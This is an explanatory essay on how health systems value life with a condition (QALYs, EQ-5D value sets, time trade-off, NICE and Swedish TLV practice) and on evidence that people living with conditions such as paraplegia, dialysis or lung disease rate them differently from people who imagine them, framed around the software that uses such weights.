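# Whose Valuation Should Count When AI Systems Weigh Lives Lived with a Condition

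## How health systems put a number on living with a condition

People who have lived with paraplegia for some years often rate that life higher than people who have only tried to imagine it. This matters in practice because health systems turn such ratings into numbers. Economists use the numbers to compare very different treatments, such as a drug that adds two years of life with cancer and a pump that eases chronic pain, and public bodies draw on the comparison when they decide what to pay for.

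Suppose a woman who has used a wheelchair since a spinal cord injury ten years ago says she would give up one of her next ten years to spend the rest in full health. A man of her age who has never had such an injury imagines living with one and says he would give up four. On a scale where 0 is equivalent to being dead and 1 is full health, the usual arithmetic gives life with paraplegia a quality weight of 0.9 from her answer and 0.6 from his. Her answer is a first-hand valuation because she lives in the state she is rating, while his is a public valuation because he is a member of the general public imagining it.

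Software that helps allocate care needs a figure like this or a substitute for it. A decision-support tool, which is software that produces scores, rankings or recommendations for decisions about treatment, priority or coverage, can take its weights from a published table. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in words, can produce a judgment about life with paraplegia without using a table. Either way, somebody's view of that life may affect who gets care, and the question is whose view it should be.

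### From years to QALYs

Most health economists count in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in any other state counts as one year multiplied by the state's quality weight. Over a life that passes through several states the products add up:

QALYs = (years in state A × weight of A) + (years in state B × weight of B) + …

Four years at a weight of 0.8 followed by six years at 0.5 add up to 3.2 + 3.0 = 6.2 QALYs. If people judge a state to be worse than being dead, its weight is negative and time spent in it reduces the total. Analysts also discount future costs and health effects. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on what to fund, discounts both by 3.5% a year, so a QALY ten years away counts for about 0.71 of a QALY today. The examples here leave discounting out.

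Analysts calculate a new treatment's cost per QALY by dividing its extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings, both compared with existing care. A drug that costs £60,000 more and yields two more QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY. NICE compares that figure with a threshold, which was £20,000 to £30,000 for more than two decades, until the government approved a rise to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026, according to Building Better Healthcare's *NICE hikes cost-effectiveness threshold for new NHS drugs* (2025). Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) considers whether the cost per QALY is reasonable given how severe the condition is, according to its *Health economics*.

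A higher weight raises the amount a health service can justify spending to extend the lives of people with a condition but lowers the amount it can justify spending to cure them, so whoever supplies the weight influences both decisions. Suppose a treatment gives someone with paraplegia ten more years of life but leaves the paraplegia unchanged. The gain is 9 QALYs using the woman's weight of 0.9 and 6 using the man's weight of 0.6. At £30,000 per QALY, the health service could justify spending up to £270,000 in the first case and £180,000 in the second for the same ten years. This difference lies behind the charge that QALYs discriminate against disabled people. Now suppose there is a cure for someone who would have lived the ten years anyway. Each year gains the difference between the weight and 1, so the cure is worth 1 QALY using her weight and 4 using his, and the health service could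 justify spending up to £30,000 or £120,000.

### How a weight is made

Calculating a weight usually starts with describing the person's health, and the most common tool for this is the EQ-5D questionnaire. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities (such as work, study and housework), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, people rate each on a scale from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems or unable to do the activity). The five answers form a profile, such as 21111, which means slight problems with mobility and none elsewhere. There are 3,125 (5⁵) possible profiles, and the worst is 55555. An older version with three levels, the EQ-5D-3L, has 243.

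To put a value on a profile, researchers ask people to make choices that reveal how bad they think the state is. In the time trade-off, a respondent compares 10 years in the described state, followed by death, with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at 7 years, then 10 × w = 7 × 1, and the state's weight w is 0.7. This calculation assumes, as the QALY formula does, that ten years in a state are worth exactly ten times as much as one year in it.

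The task needs a second form for respondents who would rather die at once than spend any time in the state. The usual "composite" version puts 10 years of full health before the 10 years in the state and compares that sequence with a shorter life in full health. Someone who judges the sequence equal to 5 healthy years has in effect given up 5 healthy years to avoid the 10 years in the state, so 10 + 10w = 5 and w = −0.5. A respondent who would give up all 10 healthy years gives the state a value of −1, the lowest the task allows.

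The standard gamble replaces time with risk. The respondent chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. If the two seem equally good at p = 0.7, the weight is again 0.7, because the gamble is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. The answer also depends on how the person feels about risk, which has nothing to do with the state. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents say which of two profiles is better. This task is easier, but it yields only the distances between states, so analysts need other data to place "dead" on the scale.

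In a simpler method, the visual analogue scale, people mark how good a health state is on a line, often from 0 to 100. Many studies of patients have used it. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation for a health state classification*, list its weaknesses: respondents favour round numbers, they don't have to give anything up for better health, and their marks have no fixed relation to being dead unless they are also asked about that.

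Researchers cannot ask the public to value all 3,125 profiles, so they collect values for a selection and estimate the rest with a statistical model. The resulting table is called a value set. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* (Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Between August and December 2024, interviewers surveyed 1,200 adults face to face in 12 Nigerian states, chosen to match the population in age, sex and education. People who were acutely ill were excluded. Each respondent valued 10 profiles from a pool of 86 by composite time trade-off, then chose between the two profiles in each of 12 pairs. Interviewers used life in a wheelchair as the practice example to teach the trade-off.

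After losing three interviews to technical faults, the team fitted 34 models, some to all the answers and some without those that respondents or quality checks had flagged as doubtful. The model they chose leaves the flagged answers out and uses both kinds of data. It consists of 21 numbers. To score any profile other than 11111, start from 1, subtract 0.009, and then subtract the figure for each problem:

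| | Level 2 (slight) | Level 3 (moderate) | Level 4 (severe) | Level 5 (extreme or unable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.197 | 0.335 |
| Self-care | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 0.263 |
| Usual activities | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.188 | 0.282 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.045 | 0.115 | 0.288 | 0.479 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.041 | 0.087 | 0.207 | 0.365 |

Profile 21111 scores 1 − 0.009 − 0.028 = 0.963. Profile 55555 loses all five figures in the last column and scores −0.733, so a year in that state subtracts nearly three quarters of a QALY from the total. Pain lowers the score most. In every row, the score drops much more between moderate and severe problems than between slight and moderate ones.

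Weights are given to three decimal places, which suggests more agreement among respondents than there was. Their answers varied more for worse health states, and about 3.3% of the time trade-off answers were at the minimum of −1. Value sets also differ considerably between countries, with the worst profile weighted at −0.493 in Ghana and −1.116 in Uganda. Yusuf and colleagues take this as a reason for each country to have its own value set. Some differences between countries may reflect how the surveys were run, though the Ghanaian and Ugandan teams used the same protocol and still got very different results.

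The person who fills in the questionnaire also affects the weight, even when the public has set every figure in the table. A man with paraplegia might report being unable to walk about, moderate problems with self-care and usual activities, slight pain and no anxiety. His profile would be 53321, which has a weight of 0.449 in the Nigerian table. Brazier and colleagues cite a patient with a spinal cord injury who, when a question mentioned walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling". If the man read the mobility question that way and reported no problems getting about, his profile would be 13321 and his weight 0.784, although his body and the public's valuations would be the same.

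### Who is asked, and what they rate

Brazier and colleagues separate two questions that people often merge into a choice between patients' values and the public's. One is whether researchers ask patients or members of the public, and the other is whether those people rate a health state described to them or the state they are in. Combining the answers gives four kinds of study.

| | They rate a described state | They rate their own current state |
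|---|---|---|
| **Members of the general public** | The usual national value set, such as Nigeria's | Population health surveys, such as one of 46,169 people in Sweden and one of 120,709 in China |
| **Patients with a condition** | Patients judging states that they may never have been in | Studies of particular patient groups, such as one of 3,376 people with eight conditions |

Every valuation in the right-hand column is first-hand. A population survey about people's own health will include people with paraplegia, and their answers are as first-hand as those from a hospital study. In the lower left cell, a patient with paraplegia who values a description of severe depression may know no more about that state than anyone else. Some members of the public will happen to have been in one of the states described to them, or to have cared for a relative who was. In *Whom should we ask?*, a review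 of the arguments on both sides, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) add that writers have used "experience-based" to mean several of these things at once.

Most published comparisons set the upper left cell against the lower right one, so they change both the people and the task. When patients rate their own lives higher than the public rates a description, the difference could come from patients' experience of the health state, or from their rating a whole life while the public had only five short phrases to go on. Comparing the two cells of the upper row changes only the task, which is one reason the Swedish and Chinese surveys are useful.

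People who rate their own health also have to use their imagination. A woman with long-standing lung disease who values her own health in a time trade-off has to picture full health, which she may not have had for decades. Brazier and colleagues think this may be as hard for her as picturing lung disease is for a healthy person. She also has to assume that her health will stay the same for ten years and that she will then die. Respondents may well not assume this, and researchers know little about what they have in mind when they answer. For these reasons, Brazier and colleagues prefer the term "own health state valuation" to "experience-based utility".

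First-hand values are also hardest to collect for the most severe states. Few people are in very poor health at any one time, and those who are may be unable or unwilling to take part in a survey. In the Swedish survey, which used the three-level questionnaire, 0.1% of respondents, or about 46 people, reported the worst level of mobility. The people most affected by their condition may be the most likely to decline, which would raise first-hand weights. It is also hard to justify asking someone with a terminal illness how many of their remaining years they would trade for a recovery they cannot have. A value set built from first-hand answers can therefore have plenty of data for mild and moderate states but only a few dozen respondents for severe ones.

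### Which valuations agencies accept

Official practice mostly favours the public's valuations. In 1996 the Washington Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, an American expert group, concluded that for allocating resources "the relevant preferences are those of the general public", as Helgesson and colleagues quote it. Agencies elsewhere had built that choice into their own rules long before a second panel revised the American recommendations in 2016. Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, called it the orthodoxy, and he thought it hard to defend relying only on an uninformed public or only on patients.

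NICE asks patients to describe their own health, normally on the EQ-5D questionnaire. If they cannot, it prefers a carer's description to a health professional's. A representative sample of the UK population supplies the values for those descriptions, through a method that requires them to choose between alternatives. So a man with paraplegia describes his own health, but members of the public determine the value assigned to it. A company may argue that the EQ-5D misses something important about a condition and, with enough evidence, use another questionnaire. It may also show the committee an analysis with different values if it justifies doing so and presents the standard analysis too.

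On 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would replace the three-level value set behind those figures with a new UK set for the EQ-5D-5L, as Lamb reported in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, 1,200 adults each valued 10 states by time trade-off in 2023, all but 98 of them over Zoom. The old set dates from the 1990s. The new one barely changes the value of the worst state, from −0.594 to −0.567, but gives more weight to anxiety or depression and usual activities. The amendments that NICE put out for consultation in April 2026 replaced the questionnaire and the value set but kept the rule that the public supplies the values.

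Even so, the switch changes which treatments look worth funding. The public is now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, according to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* (2026), though NICE attributes part of the shift to the new questionnaire and better survey and modelling methods. When NICE had 37 past appraisals recalculated, cancer medicines became more cost-effective, while medicines for other conditions that improved quality of life without extending life became less so. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) puts the fall in the latter group's QALY gains at 37.5%. NICE accepted that the new value set could disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions, and proposed to address this through the existing flexibility in its methods.

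The effect is in the direction one would expect from the paraplegia arithmetic, because rating ill health as milder makes added years count for more and relief count for less. If people with a condition rate their lives higher than the public does, using their valuations would probably have the same effect, so a change meant to respect how disabled people see their lives could make it harder to fund treatments that ease their conditions. The switch to the new value set also matters for software. NICE planned to apply the set only to evaluations that begin after the change, and a tool with the old table built in would keep scoring patients by the public's views from the 1990s until someone replaced the table.

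Sweden has been the main exception. In its guidance, in the English version that Helgesson and colleagues quote, TLV preferred weights from "persons in the health condition in question" to averages from a population judging a description, but it did not ban public valuations. To go with the guidance, Swedish researchers used the survey of some 46,000 people to produce a set of weights for the three-level questionnaire, by both time trade-off and visual analogue scale. A set for the five-level version followed.

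That guidance no longer reflects the current rules. TLV issued it as general advice in 2003, and in a consultation that closed on 20 February 2026 it proposed to repeal the advice and issue new general guidelines. These apply from 1 October 2026, together with a seventh version of the agency's handbook for companies, according to *TLV update* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Quantify Research. The summary describes some provisions, such as the criteria for very rare diseases, as moved but unchanged in principle. The 2003 preference for first-hand weights is good evidence of how Sweden made decisions for two decades, but anyone building a tool for use there now should take the rule on weights from the new guidelines.

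## How far people living with a condition and people imagining it disagree, and why

The 0.3 difference between the woman and the man in the paraplegia example was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Measured differences range from about 0.3 down to zero, and in some comparisons the public gives the higher value. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), by Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, cites a 1978 report by Sackett and Torrance in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39.

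Researchers often call this pattern the disability paradox. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. People who cite the paradox seldom mention that nearly half did not. Interviewees tied their ratings, good or bad, to their relationships and to a balance between body, mind and spirit. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed only disabled people, so their figure can't show how far outsiders would have misjudged the same lives.

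### How large the gap is

The broadest estimate comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, a doctoral thesis, reprints it from an article written with Stiggelbout the year before. They found 30 studies in which patients and other people had valued health states directly. Most of the other people were members of the public, and some were health professionals or people answering on a patient's behalf. Patients gave higher values by 0.20 standard deviations, a small difference by the usual convention. Its size in quality weights depended on the method and on what the patients were valuing:

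| Method | Comparisons | Patients' average minus the others' |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 24 | +0.01 (could be chance) |
| Visual analogue scale | 22 | +0.04 |
| Time trade-off, all studies | 25 | +0.05 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing a description | 22 | +0.02 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing their own health | 3 | +0.24 |

Over ten years of life, a difference of 0.02 adds up to 0.2 QALYs, and a difference of 0.24 adds up to 2.4 QALYs. Patients and the public nearly agree when they do the same task, and differ widely only when patients value the life they are leading. But that contrast rests on three comparisons, and it lost statistical significance when Peeters and Stiggelbout corrected for the number of tests they had run. They declined to draw practical conclusions from it. They also left out studies of mental illness, so none of these averages covers depression.

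Peeters and Stiggelbout suspect that the standard gamble hides a difference between people living with a condition and people imagining it, because dislike of risk pushes most answers near the top of the scale, where there is little room to disagree.

*Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025) found a gap of the usual modest size between thyroid cancer survivors and the US public. Using time trade-off, 72 survivors and 70 members of the public valued ten descriptions of the disease and its treatment, and the survivors gave higher values to all ten. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the average difference was 0.044, or about five months in ten years, and was similar for descriptions with and without complications. The survivors were not valuing their own health, and some descriptions were far from their own experience. One described a tumour that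 doctors only monitor, whereas most of the survivors with available records had had their whole thyroid removed. The researchers planned to recruit 94 people for each group but stopped at about 70 because the difference was already statistically significant. Stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect.

Other cancer studies differ on which group gives the higher values. The thyroid paper cites one in which the public gave lower values than survivors to descriptions of breast cancer. In another, the public gave higher values than breast and colorectal cancer patients to general descriptions of health, and the difference grew as the health described got worse. The diagnosis alone therefore does not predict which group will give the lower values.

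Even when first-hand values are higher than the public's for most health states, using them can lower the average for a group of patients. A team at the Helmholtz Centre in Munich found this for most of the disease groups it examined, including people with stroke, heart attack, diabetes and cancer, according to ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life* (2014). It can happen when most patients are in the few mild states that have lower first-hand values than public ones. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are in a mild state, weighted 0.85 first-hand and 0.90 by the public, and the other 20 are in severe states, weighted 0.5 first-hand and 0.4 by the public. The first-hand average is 0.78 and the public's is 0.80. A developer who switched to first-hand values to be kinder to patients could therefore lower many of their scores.

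### What dialysis patients feel and what healthy people predict

Patients might rate their lives highly for reasons that have little to do with how they feel from day to day. Some may not want to seem like complainers to the people who look after them, and some may remember good moments better than bad ones. To avoid relying on memory, Riis and colleagues recorded moods as they happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 haemodialysis patients and 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. A machine filtered the patients' blood for about three hours, usually three times a week. For a week, the computer beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute or two-hour period of the day, and the person rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

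The dialysis patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy group's 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At the end of the week, the healthy group read a description of life on dialysis and predicted how they would feel if they had lived that way for at least a year. Their predictions averaged −0.38, meaning they expected to feel bad on balance, although the patients felt good on balance.

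The same data count against three other explanations. The patients did not exaggerate, since their recollection of the week also averaged 0.70. The healthy group remembered their own week as worse than it had been (0.60 against a recorded 0.83) and may have been too gloomy about other people's lives as well, but an error of 0.23 cannot account for a forecast that missed by more than a full point. The description did not make dialysis sound worse than it is, at least to readers who knew it. When patients predicted their moods from the same text, their predictions averaged 0.63, almost exactly what they reported for a typical week.

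Patients overestimated how good their mood would be if they had never had kidney disease. They predicted an average of 1.16, well above what healthy people recorded. A patient who makes this mistake in a time trade-off will offer to give up too many years of life for full health, which makes the resulting weight for life with the disease too low.

### Whether patients use the scale differently

High ratings could also come from response shift, a change in what a person means by a point on the scale. After months of severe breathlessness, a woman may call her present life 70 out of 100 when she would once have called the same life 50. People do adjust scales this way. In an experiment described in *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008), older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect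 health for a 20-year-old. When the top was simply "perfect health", they seemed to have their own age in mind.

Lacey and colleagues used rank order to test whether patients merely use higher numbers than other people, which would raise all their ratings and leave the order unchanged. They asked 265 people with chronic lung disease, 366 people with diabetes and 456 people with neither to rate 25 conditions and misfortunes, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). Both groups of patients ranked their own disease higher than other people did, but rated the rest of the list much as everyone else did. People with lung disease rated diabetes no higher than healthy people did.

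This is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use the scale, but it does not rule out that some patients apply a gentler standard only to their own illness. Riis and colleagues could not rule out response shift in the mood reports they collected either, though they thought it unlikely, partly because earlier work had found a larger gap on scales with clearly defined points.

The lung disease results also show how much ratings depend on the task. Healthy people rated a one-sentence description of the disease at 54.4. The test statistic that Lacey and colleagues report implies that patients with lung disease rated the same description only about three points higher. Yet the 115 patients who said it matched their own condition rated their lives at 72.3. Most of the difference between patients and healthy people therefore appeared when patients rated their own lives, not when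 they rated the disease as an item on a list. Diabetes patients, by contrast, rated the description of diabetes about ten points above healthy people's 63.6, so much of their disagreement was about the disease itself.

### What imagination leaves out, and attempts to correct it

People who imagine life with paraplegia tend to think of stairs and wheelchairs and forget the friends, meals and television that would stay much the same. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that it is a less plausible cause of the gap than the neglect of adaptation. Adaptation covers the changes in skills, activities, goals or outlook by which people come to live well, or to feel better, with a condition.

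People imagining a condition may also focus on the wrong period. Helgesson and colleagues quote a proposed "Peak-Start Rule", which holds that respondents concentrate on the worst and the most immediate effects of a change in health. For many conditions the worst effects are the immediate ones, so respondents would judge the decades after an injury by the first weeks.

In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) tested whether thinking about adaptation changes how people value life with paraplegia. Their online survey of 359 people used the person trade-off, which asks how many people one programme would have to save to be as worthwhile as another that saves a given number. Some respondents considered saving people who already had paraplegia, and others considered saving people who would become paraplegic in the process.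 Half of each group first did an exercise that encouraged them to think about their ability to adapt to bad events, including paraplegia. The exercise raised the value of saving lives with paraplegia relative to healthy lives, and it brought the values for pre-existing and new paraplegia to within 2% of each other. Thinking about the onset of paraplegia therefore seems to lower valuations, and thinking about adaptation can offset this effect.

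A similar exercise that asked people to think about adaptation did not change the values they gave in time trade-off and standard gamble, the methods that produce most quality weights. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel's *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008) reports this result for 1,117 Americans who valued paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation, a colostomy and severe pain. The researchers suggest that thinking about adaptation changes what people expect a condition to feel like without changing how much they would give up to avoid it.

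Hearing from patients had more effect. McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010), in *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, interviewed 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns about mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis. Half valued the three states, listened to recordings of patients talking about how they lived with the disease, and valued the states again. Most of the values rose. The other half heard the recordings first, and their values matched the first group's second round, which makes it less likely that people had changed their answers to please the interviewer. The second group then saw the time trade-off values that patients had given, which changed only their trade-off value for severe arthritis.

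The recordings may have overstated how well people adapt. They came from a website meant to support patients, and one speaker swam for an hour every weekday morning. The first round of descriptions also did not mention arthritis, so learning the name of the disease may have changed some answers. Even so, specific accounts from people with the condition changed time trade-off values, although a general reminder about resilience had not. Researchers who want better-informed public values would do well to start with such accounts.

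Even first-hand knowledge of a condition may fade after the condition ends. Lacey and colleagues cite a study whose title reports that former colostomy patients gave lower ratings than current patients. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, so lack of experience cannot explain the difference.

### Where adaptation falls short

The best-known study of adaptation, published by Brickman and colleagues in 1978, compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 lottery winners. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* reports that both groups returned to their earlier happiness. Lacey and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, saying the paralysed people had adapted to a large extent but were still less happy than the comparison group. *Adaptation to disability* also notes that most research on the subject measures happiness only after the disability began. Such studies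 can show improvement, but not whether people returned to their earlier happiness.

National surveys that question the same people every year can show how life satisfaction changes after someone becomes disabled. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) followed 679 people in a German survey for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in a British survey for shorter periods. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2008) also used British data and estimated that people recovered 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was. The two analyses differ on how much people recover, but in both a good part of the loss remains.

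Some people's ratings of their lives do not improve in the period studied. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 patients after surgery that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where waste collects in a bag. The change was permanent for 30 of them and potentially reversible for the other 41. On a ladder from 0 (worst possible life) to 10 (best possible), the permanent group's rating rose from 5.57 a week after leaving hospital to 6.89 at six months, while the reversible group's fell from 5.80 to 5.29. The groups reported similar trouble with symptoms. Smith and colleagues think the hope of a cure may keep people from adjusting. The groups were small, and they differed in their illnesses, a difference the researchers could only partly adjust for.

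People who have recently become disabled can overestimate how much they will adapt. In two studies in the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues found that these patients predicted a significant improvement in their wellbeing but reported little. Using their forecasts instead of those of healthy people, who underestimate adaptation, would therefore introduce the opposite error.

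People also adapt to some conditions more than others. OHE, a British health economics research organisation, describes a study in which people who had lived longer with diabetes, asthma or migraine reported better health than those diagnosed more recently. The study did not find this pattern for depression or cancer. One would expect little adaptation to depression, because low mood is the condition itself.

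The public may therefore rank conditions in the wrong order as well as rate them too low. On average, all of Lacey and colleagues' respondents together rated paraplegia at 32 and periodic depression at 53. If people adapt to paralysis much more than to depression, the order could be different for those who live with these conditions. Riis and colleagues suggest that considering patients' moods might change spending priorities between these two conditions.

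These studies are weaker evidence about conditions whose main symptom is constant pain. The dialysis patients were in good moods, which healthy people badly misjudged, but they reported only slightly more pain than the healthy group did (1.4 against 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 6).

### People missing from the samples

Everyone in these studies was alive and well enough to answer. Only 35% of the eligible dialysis patients joined the study by Riis and colleagues, so the team gave a short questionnaire to most of those who had declined. Their average mood was 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70, so it is unlikely that only cheerful patients had volunteered. The questionnaire did not cover patients who had already died, or the 45 whom the researchers excluded because they were blind, deaf or illiterate, had dementia or did not speak English. Everyone in the study had been on dialysis for at least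 three months, and the average was more than three years.

Smith and colleagues began with 71 patients, of whom 45 returned the last questionnaire. Eight of those who left had died or become sicker, and the researchers say the remaining group was healthier than such patients in general. The trend was the same among patients who answered at both the beginning and the end, so the dropouts did not create the improvement, but the trend may not hold for sicker patients.

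Suppose 100 people develop a condition. Within a year, 20 die or become too ill to answer a survey, and would have rated their lives at 0.3. The other 80 rate theirs at 0.8. The survey average is therefore 0.8, which is 0.1 higher than the average for all 100 people. The 0.8 figure is the better guide to what another year is worth to someone who has lived with the condition for a decade, but it is too optimistic for someone diagnosed last week. A healthy person imagining the condition may be thinking of all 100 people, in which case part of their apparent forecasting error is a correct forecast about a different group.

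### What doctors believe

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors' judgments are closer to patients' own than the public's are. One might expect them to be, because doctors see the patients who drop out of research as well as many who do well. In the visual analogue scale studies that Peeters and Stiggelbout pooled, professionals and people answering for patients gave values much like patients', while the public's were 0.07 lower.

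For *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 practising US physicians. Of these, 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people, and only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care.

The 82.4% that critics often cite as proof of prejudice comes from a question about whether disabled people's lives are better or worse, not by how much. A doctor who answers "worse" may be right about the average, since average wellbeing was also lower among disabled or chronically ill people in Lucas's surveys and in the ratings collected by Lacey and colleagues. But many disabled people rate their lives as good, and a doctor who assumes otherwise about a particular patient may offer that patient less care. Medical software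 often uses data from doctors' notes and decisions, so it could spread the same assumption.

### How much of the gap is error

Two of the studies include healthy people's ratings of both their own lives and life with the condition, which allows a rough comparison between the loss healthy people imagine and the loss patients experience. The imagined loss is the difference between those two ratings. The experienced loss is estimated as the difference between healthy people's and patients' ratings of their own lives.

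| | Healthy people, own life | Healthy people, imagining the condition | People living with it | Share of the imagined loss that is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis (mood, −2 to 2) | 0.83 | −0.38 | 0.70 | 89% |
| Lung disease (quality of life, 0 to 100) | 82.7 | 54.4 | 72.3 | 63% |
| Diabetes (quality of life, 0 to 100) | 82.7 | 63.6 | 75.9 | 64% |

For dialysis, the uncertainty in a sample of 49 pairs would allow a true loss of about 0.3, which would lower the share to roughly three quarters. Missing patients, and any response shift that the tests failed to detect, would lower all three figures further. In the lung disease and diabetes study, healthy people rated a whole life in the first column but a condition in the middle one, so some of the difference reflects the change of task. With those allowances, more than half of the loss that healthy people imagine for these three conditions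 is probably error. The rest looks like a real loss, and the long-running surveys suggest that the real loss may be larger for disability in general. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a review of the evidence, likewise finds that patients misreport their wellbeing and healthy people mispredict it.

Nobody can yet divide the gap in time trade-off weights in the same way. A mood forecast can be checked against recorded moods, but willingness to give up years of life is a preference, with no matching measurement. *Thinking about it* points out that people would often give up much of their remaining lives to be rid of conditions they seem to have adapted to well. In its data, from 1,173 US surveys, the trade-off answers correlated with how often and how intensely people had negative thoughts about their health. Someone can be in a good mood most of the day and still mind her illness enough to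 trade years of life for a cure.

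## Whether a valuation should measure choices, feelings or forecasts

A contented patient may still be willing to trade years of life for a cure. Her mood suggests a quality weight near 1, but her willingness to trade suggests a lower one. Both valuations come from the patient, so a health service that has decided to use patients' valuations still has to decide what a quality weight should measure.

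### Four meanings of utility

Economists call the value of an outcome its utility, but the word has several meanings, which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish in *Back to Bentham*. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in people's choices, and researchers infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad life feels as a person lives it, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in the eighteenth century. Remembered utility is a person's judgment of an episode once it is over. Predicted utility is a belief about how an outcome will feel.

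To show that choices may not reflect feelings, they imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is as willing to use that toaster as the other. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more, yet 69% chose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the "peak-end" rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last moments,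 and almost ignore how long it lasted. Memory is therefore a poor basis for QALYs, which multiply quality by time.

To call such a choice a mistake, one needs a way to add up feelings over time. Kahneman and colleagues derive one from three conditions:

- Adding a period that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
- Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total for the whole.

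Given some technical assumptions, they prove that these conditions hold if and only if episodes rank in the order of

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is how the person feels at time t, and v converts ratings of feeling into values that can be added up, with a neutral feeling at 0. The formula works like the one for QALYs, with feelings in place of survey weights. An hour at a given level counts the same whether it comes early or late, and two hours count twice as much as one.

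### What a time trade-off measures

A time trade-off measures decision utility, whoever answers it. When members of the public answer, their choice rests on a forecast. Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013) point out in *Sick but satisfied* that surveys usually describe the health state without indicating what living in it is like. Respondents therefore have to imagine that part. In a published lecture, *QALYs versus Experience*, Kahneman (2008) argued that the result measures fear. In his view, a sighted person who considers blindness in a survey is reporting how much the prospect frightens her.

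A patient who values her own condition knows what it is like, but she is still making a choice rather than reporting a feeling. Her choice also depends partly on a forecast, because she has to imagine full health. Brazier and colleagues therefore count her answer as decision utility too. Similarly, the Swedish time trade-off weights called "experience-based" record what people with experience of a condition chose, not how they felt. A mark on a visual analogue scale is arguably closer to a report of present experience.

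### The case for weighting states by experience

Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that choices are unlikely to provide meaningful data about how different health states feel, and that economists should measure experience more directly. With steps that each of them has set out elsewhere, the argument runs as follows:

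1. A quality weight should express how good or bad life in a health state is for the people living it.
2. That depends on how they feel over time, and their feelings depend largely on what they are paying attention to.
3. People who have been in a state for a long time mostly pay attention to other things.
4. A valuation question makes respondents concentrate on the state, and their answers depend on what they concentrate on.
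5. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to how good or bad life in the state is.
6. Researchers can measure feelings directly, so the weights should come from those measurements.

Some evidence supports the claims about attention. Kahneman described a survey in which Americans with more valuable cars said they got more pleasure from them (a correlation of 0.35), but the car's value was unrelated to how much they had enjoyed that morning's commute. People enjoy a good car when they think about it, but they seldom think about it on the way to work. He thought paraplegia was similar, a "part-time" state that matters when a person thinks about it or when it gets in the way. Chronic pain and depression are exceptions because they continue to hold a person's attention, which would explain why people adapt to them so little.

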